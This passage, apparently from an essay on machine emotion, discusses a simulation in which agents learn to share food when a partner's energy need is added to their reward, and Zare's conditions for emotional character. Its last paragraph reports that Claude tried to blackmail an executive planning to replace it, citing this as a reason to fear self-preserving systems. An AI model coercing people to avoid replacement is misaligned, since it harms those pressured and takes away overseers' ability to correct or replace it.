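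This kind of care may extend only to people who are useful to the robot. One proposed application is care of the elderly, but a frail man in bed may do little for a robot's future options, and the robot might gain more empowerment by saving its battery than by helping him. For the theory to work here, the robot would have to extend its sense of self to him even though he could offer it almost nothing.

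*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tests when simulated agents that regulate their own energy will help each other. In the simplest test, one agent has food and its partner cannot get any on its own. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of falling to low at each step. The first agent can eat the food or pass it to its partner. The training program rewards the first agent for reducing its own "drive", which is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low.

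An agent with only this reward kept the food. It still did so when it could observe the partner's energy. In a third version, the researchers made the partner's need part of the agent's own:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

Feeding a partner with low energy now reduced the agent's total drive by about 0.5 × (3.00 − 0.05) ≈ 1.5, and the agent learned to share. When it could also observe the partner's energy, it passed food more often at the moments when the partner needed it.

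The researchers found the same pattern when the agents had to move to fetch and carry food. In one experiment, the agent had to infer its partner's energy from an outward signal, much as people read faces. It learned to do this by first matching its own signals to its own energy. Pairs lasted about 350 steps on average when the agent could only observe its partner's need, and more than 2,100 when that need also counted toward its own drive.

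The successes are partly built in, since an agent tends to do what its reward favours. The failures are more informative. An agent could have something to lose and information about another's need and still not help, much like the offenders who knew right from wrong but did not care. In one setting, an accident could leave either agent unable to move until the other fed it, yet the agents did not learn to help each other without the shared drive.

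This suggests that shared vulnerability is not enough by itself. But the simulations are not a fair test of Christov-Moore and colleagues' theory, which concerns agents that look far ahead. A reward 100 steps away counted for only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 as much as an immediate one, and each agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps, so the agents had little reason to invest in a partner who might rescue them later.

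### Function or flesh

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that Claude's emotion representations influence its behaviour, but argues that emotional character requires three more things. The first is regulatory embodiment, which means that some internal variable, such as battery charge or sensor damage, must affect whether the system can keep working and must change what it attends to and does.

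Zare also requires temporal continuity, so that emotional episodes build up into a history. A person can stay grateful for years because a favour has changed how she sees her benefactor. A chatbot can look up a favour in an old conversation, but this would count as continuity only if the favour had lastingly changed its evaluations. Finally, Zare requires the system to have a model of itself tied to stable values. Without one, it could not be insulted or feel ashamed of what it had done.

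On Zare's account, robots with homeostatic drives can meet the first condition. They may have momentary emotional states with real stakes, but no character. Language models are a level below these robots because the models' representations of emotion come mainly from patterns in human text.

A moral intuition may not require anything as demanding as continuity and a self-model. A student who hears about Julie and Mark for the first time can react at once, despite having no history with them. Shame, resentment and regret depend much more on a remembered past. A machine could therefore lack character in Zare's sense and still have moral intuitions in the role sense.

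The condition about bodies is more directly relevant, and functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, will question it. If a written message about a low battery made a system stop its work and find a charger, the message would seem to do everything hunger does. Zare replies that a system can ignore or contradict a sentence about an empty battery, but it can't keep running on one. Zare adds that a text loop would meet the condition if it constrained the system just as firmly.

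This reply concedes most of the functionalist's position. It requires that something can go wrong for the system regardless of what it writes, and a biological body is only one way to meet that requirement. Yoshida and Man's agents had no biological body or real battery, but a number in a simulation guided what they learned to do, much as hunger guides an animal. A chatbot's session may also end when it uses up its token allowance, but this would meet Zare's condition only if the shrinking allowance also changed what the model attended to and did.

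The functionalist reply applies to intuitions defined by the role they play. Someone who thinks feeling depends on living tissue can accept the whole reply and still deny that a simulated agent feels anything when its energy runs low.

Giving a machine stakes of its own would not give it good values either. Zare warns that a system that preserves itself can be dangerous, and Claude's attempts to blackmail the executive who planned to replace it are a reason to take the warning seriously. The simulated agents that shared their food were harmless, but they had learned only to keep a combined drive low, and did not judge whether keeping the food to themselves would have been wrong.
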